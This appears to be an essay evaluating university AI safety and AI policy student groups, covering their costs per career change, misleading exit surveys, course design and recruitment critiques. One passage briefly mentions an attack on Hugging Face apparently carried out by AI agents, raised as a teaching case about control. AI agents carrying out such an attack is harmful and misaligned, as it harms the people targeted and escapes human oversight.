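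He also doubts that most members could explain what a token is (a piece of text that a language model processes as a unit) or how the compute used to train a model differs from the compute used to run it. A legislative aide working on AI would need to understand that difference in compute. He describes himself as more of a policy person than a technical one and suggests that future organisers bring in computer scientists to teach this material.

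He says he is fairly confident that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy who otherwise would not be. He put in about 15 hours a week and estimates that each of the five other organisers put in about five. Over a semester of roughly 14 weeks, his own figures give

his time: 15 × 14 = 210 hours

other organisers' time: 5 × 5 × 14 = 350 hours

time per career change: (210 + 350) / 3 ≈ 187 hours

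That is between four and five weeks of full-time work for each change. If only one of the three would otherwise have done something else, the figure rises to 560 hours. He has no way to check, and a student's plans in May may change after the first few job rejections. Still, even 560 hours would be a modest amount of volunteers' time to put into someone who then spent a career in government.

### British Columbia, Georgia Tech and Harvard

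Lucy and Josh founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver in 2024, and they tested one of the main assumptions behind student groups. Josh suspected that students think so little about their choice of career that hearing strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them.

The launch event drew more than 50 people, and 58 applied for the first technical introduction, of whom the group accepted 32. At the first session, 22 participants rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. At the seventh session 16 answered, and the results had barely changed. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced some of them. But Josh concluded that the group probably hadn't had a big effect on participants' career plans.

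UBC AI Safety offered much less to students interested in policy. It had nobody to lead an introductory governance course, so it ran a drop-in reading group instead. About five people attended on average, and the leaders spent two to four hours a week preparing. Lucy and Josh recommend a programme that requires more commitment.

Georgia Tech's results look much stronger. In the 2025–26 academic year, more than 15 members of its AI Safety Initiative obtained paid fellowships or full-time jobs. Some went into policy, at the Horizon fellowship, Georgia's House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute. The group accepted more than 150 people onto its introductory courses that year, but the two figures don't give a success rate, because some of those who found positions may have joined in earlier years.

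The organisers say almost everyone in the group who has won a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, was interested in AI safety early on. They have therefore decided to focus on a few highly motivated people, and hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers. This is probably a good use of their time, but it also means many of the 15 might have found similar positions without the group.

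About 85% of participants finished Georgia Tech's policy courses, compared with about 50% for the technical ones. The policy courses admitted only about 43 people over the year, and several were not students, so the difference may come from who applied. Still, the difference suggests that policy students are no more likely than engineers to drop out.

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) has run a policy course, the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, for several years. The course lasts eight weeks, meets for two hours a week over a meal, and has no work outside the meetings. It has had over 100 applicants in the past and accepted about half, including students of law, public policy and political science.

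AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* has moved away from technical tools and towards strategy. In spring 2025, its discussion questions included how regulators could audit frontier models for dangerous abilities, and how features built into hardware might stop malicious people from creating powerful models. The questions published a year later included neither. They covered whether to pause AI development, seek American dominance or cooperate internationally; how legal liability might make developers more careful; and how well the export controls on chips had worked. A law or history student is well prepared for these questions, but will find the one about chips harder to answer without some of the technical material.

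The reading is light. In the AISST syllabus for summer 2025, the first week's material takes about 45 minutes. It consists of part of a video about neural networks, the summary of a paper on AI and national security, and two articles on how fast AI is improving. The second week covers risks, including misuse, loss of control, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. The third covers safety standards and regulation.

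### Why exit surveys mislead

Members who answered the exit survey at George Washington University gave the group an average of 8.7 out of 10. But about 50 students had come at least once, and most of them had stopped coming by the end. If the dozen regulars gave it 8.7 and the other 38 would have given it 4, the average for all 50 would be 5.1. The founder himself pointed out that he never heard from people who tried the group and didn't like it.

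People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. The same members rated how much they had learned about AI policy at an average of 8.3 out of 10, although the founder doubted that most could explain basic technical terms. They may both be right, since someone can learn a lot about Congress and little about computing, but only a test would show this. *The World of AI* (2025), an evaluation of a course for first-year engineering students, tested 168 students before and after the course, and their average score on questions about bias and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5. This is better evidence than a self-rating, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the students would have learned without the course.

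Students who drop out can also distort a before-and-after survey. At British Columbia, 22 students answered the question about their careers the first time and 16 the second. If the 16 had averaged 3.5 out of 5 at the start and the six who dropped out had averaged 2, the average would have risen from 3.1 to 3.5 without anybody changing their mind. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't match each student's two answers. Asking students to write the same private code word on both forms would solve this.

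Surveys of people already working in the field have a similar fault. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as an influence on their careers more often than anything else. This shows that many of them had belonged to such groups, but the survey left out members who went on to do something else, so it can't show how many there were. Testimonials are weaker evidence still. On the website for Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, an organiser estimates that without the programme his group would have been about five times less impactful, if it had existed at all. He may be right, but no one has measured its impact.

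An organiser can avoid some of these problems by looking up everyone who took part. For *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact surveyed and searched for all 342 people it had offered places. It judged that 18 had been working on AI safety at the start and 123 about two years later, an increase of 105. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in the other 20, but also makes the weaker claim that "most of the 20" would not be there without it.

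The course cost roughly £150,000, or about £440 a student. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people working on AI safety, or £7,500 for each of the 20 that BlueDot credits to the course. Even the second figure depends on BlueDot's own judgement about what people would have done without the course. The course was about technical research, so the figures are weak evidence about law or history students.

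BlueDot Impact rejected 108 of the 450 applicants, and could have looked up what they did afterwards as well. If many of them had also gone into AI safety, the course would deserve less credit for the graduates who did. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or give a figure for rejected applicants.

An evaluation specialist examined 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026, including BlueDot, Pathfinder and the Horizon fellowship, and found that none had published any comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Yet most of these programmes score applicants numerically, reject many of them and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need for a comparison.

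Georgia Tech's policy courses would be a good place to start comparing the later careers of accepted and rejected applicants. The group accepted about 22 of 94 applicants in autumn 2025 and 21 of 27 the following spring. Many of those it rejected in the autumn would probably have been accepted in the spring, so they should be fairly similar to those it accepted. Their later jobs are often listed on LinkedIn, so the comparison wouldn't need another survey.

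A single student group is too small to learn much by comparing its participants with similar applicants who didn't get a place. If 10% of participants and 4% of those applicants later took policy jobs, a study would need about 280 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kairos supports enough groups to reach that size by combining their records.

A comparison of borderline applicants would miss most of a programme's value if, as some organisers argue, a few exceptional members produce it. But exceptional students are also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme, so their success is weak evidence that it works.

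Evaluators may also miss benefits that appear much later, which a survey at the end of a semester cannot record. For example, the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* mentions that the founders of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, met as students at Harvard Law School.

### Choices for organisers

Organisers first have to name the group, though the name seems to matter less than what happens in the first few meetings. The founder at George Washington chose "AI policy" because he expected it to attract students who wouldn't come to something called "AI safety". He later regretted that his members had missed what he considers the most important arguments. But calling it "AI safety" might not have helped. UBC AI Safety used that name and said that it was mainly about catastrophic and existential risk, yet most of its members still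 wanted to talk about present-day problems. Lucy and Josh describe the result as a tug-of-war. Northwestern's group is called AI Safety & Governance, and its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship* covers both copyright and the prevention of AI-assisted coups.

A related choice is whether to begin those meetings with catastrophic risk or with problems students already worry about, such as jobs. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 70% of technology students, 54% of humanities students and 52% of engineering students had seriously considered changing their field because of AI. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* explains that the poll drew on volunteers from an online panel, so the exact percentages may be off. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern about AI was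 still rising among adults under 30, while among older people most of the increase had come by 2023.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of respondents agreed with a well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. The class may have persuaded them, or already concerned students may have been more likely to take it. In a national poll the previous year, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so Harvard students may be harder to convince than the general public.

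The way organisers describe a risk may matter more than what their students are studying. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 139 students and found that those in computing and data science scored higher than others when asked directly about their awareness of AI risks. But when students rated specific scenarios, the differences between fields were not statistically significant. For autonomous weapons, the average rating was 3.54 among computer science students and 3.61 among students outside computing and data science. The small sample could have missed real differences, but the results suggest that students who have never heard the phrase "AI risk" may recognise a dangerous situation as readily as programmers do.

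Leading with arguments about extinction may not achieve much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became only slightly more concerned after short readings on AI safety, a shift too small to distinguish from chance. Experts have had more time than students to settle on a view, so the result may not apply to students. But it is consistent with the career survey at British Columbia, where seven weeks of discussion barely changed people's plans.

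On the other hand, students who come for current issues often keep to those issues, as most of the George Washington memos show. A group could avoid this by starting with a real event that bears on catastrophic risk. Kairos says many recent applicants to its programmes mention the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for their interest. A group could spend its first meeting on who was responsible for the attack and which law, if any, the developer broke. Law students could contribute straight away, and asking why the agents carried it out would lead to the problem of control.

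Organisers also disagree about whether members should write or read. The George Washington founder would replace his writing programme with a reading group, which would take less of his time, and encourage memos only from members who want to write them. Lucy and Josh had a reading group and wished they had asked for more commitment. The George Washington programme's completion rate of 5 out of 12 was not unusually low. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half the participants in a BlueDot course finished their projects, up from 36% in the previous round.

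Georgia Tech's organisers found that many people on their introductory courses didn't do the reading, and are considering moving it into the sessions, as Brown already does. After an hour's reading, each member could also spend 20 minutes of the session drafting a recommendation to a named official, and improve it the following week. This wouldn't produce a polished paper, but it would be good practice for working as a legislative aide, who often has to summarise an issue on one page.

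Students also benefit from writing for a real reader. In 2025, Georgia Tech's group chose about 12 members to answer two federal requests for public comment on AI strategy, and they finished in about three weeks. This was the first time the group had directly involved public policy students and faculty. Students who help write such a response have a finished piece of work to show employers.

A group can be independent or join an existing society. The Alexander Hamilton Society gave the George Washington group its mailing list, official status and part of its funding, which saved the founder much paperwork. But the society promotes strong American leadership in the world, and students who dislike that view may stay away. To avoid bureaucracy, UBC AI Safety chose not to register as an official club, but it then struggled to book rooms all year.

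A university department or research centre can also host a student programme. The Berkman Klein Center's *Student Leaders In AI* brings together students from across Harvard, who run the programme with guidance from faculty and staff. At Stanford, students can take a course and then work in Washington for the summer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), graduate applicants needed at least one class in computer science or symbolic systems (a Stanford degree that combines computing with subjects such as philosophy), or several in engineering, so a historian could qualify by taking one class. Faculty also stay after the founders graduate, which matters because three of the main organisers at George Washington left after one semester.

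### Recruiting or educating?

Critics of the AI safety community think its recruitment begins in student groups, and organisers partly agree. In its profile on a jobs site, BlueDot Impact says its goal "isn't just to educate people" but to get them working on the most important problems. Georgia Tech's organisers advise others to identify promising members and invest in them, because people need frequent contact before they consider changing careers. Lucy and Josh suggest that a group focused on catastrophe should start small and make large-scale risks part of its culture before it expands.

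Recruiting isn't wrong in itself. The Alexander Hamilton Society does it for foreign policy, and banks do it on most large campuses. The objection is more serious when organisers present a programme as an introduction to a subject but leave out the main arguments against their own views.

The AISST syllabus offers some evidence of this. None of the 12 required readings in its first three weeks is by a critic who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated, although the international scientific report on the list describes experts' disagreements. Later weeks and optional readings may be more balanced. BASIS, the group at Berkeley, says it adopted its curriculum from Harvard's and added its own material. If a shared syllabus omits an important criticism, students at several universities could miss it.

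The groups also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, which has close ties to effective altruism, pays for most of the expansion of Kairos, which supports over 100 organisers. This funding can influence what the groups teach even without explicit instructions, because students who want funding can see what kind of group has received it before.

Many organisers have tried to design programmes that avoid this problem. The George Washington group told members they could disagree with everything the AI safety community had published. It invited a speaker from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and helped members publish memos on subjects its founder considered irrelevant. GovAI describes its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* as bipartisan and accepts people from a wide range of backgrounds. Brown's BAIST says it wants students to develop a critical perspective. Members of the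 George Washington and British Columbia groups mostly kept the interests and plans they had arrived with, which also counts against the idea that these groups indoctrinate people.

Open discussion and balanced speakers don't fully answer the objection, because organisers also choose whom to recommend for jobs. When Kairos reviewed its programmes' results, it identified about 80 people who had gone into full-time work, counting only those at organisations it considered "mission-aligned". A student who finished a course convinced that the risks were exaggerated and went to work for a senator who agreed probably wouldn't have been counted, however much they had learned.

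To measure how well a course educates its students, an organiser could ask each of them at the end to write the best case for a policy they oppose. Somebody who supports the policy could then mark it without knowing the student's own view. Students of law and philosophy routinely do this kind of exercise. The programme could also publish the jobs of everyone who completed it, including those who went to work for organisations that oppose its views.
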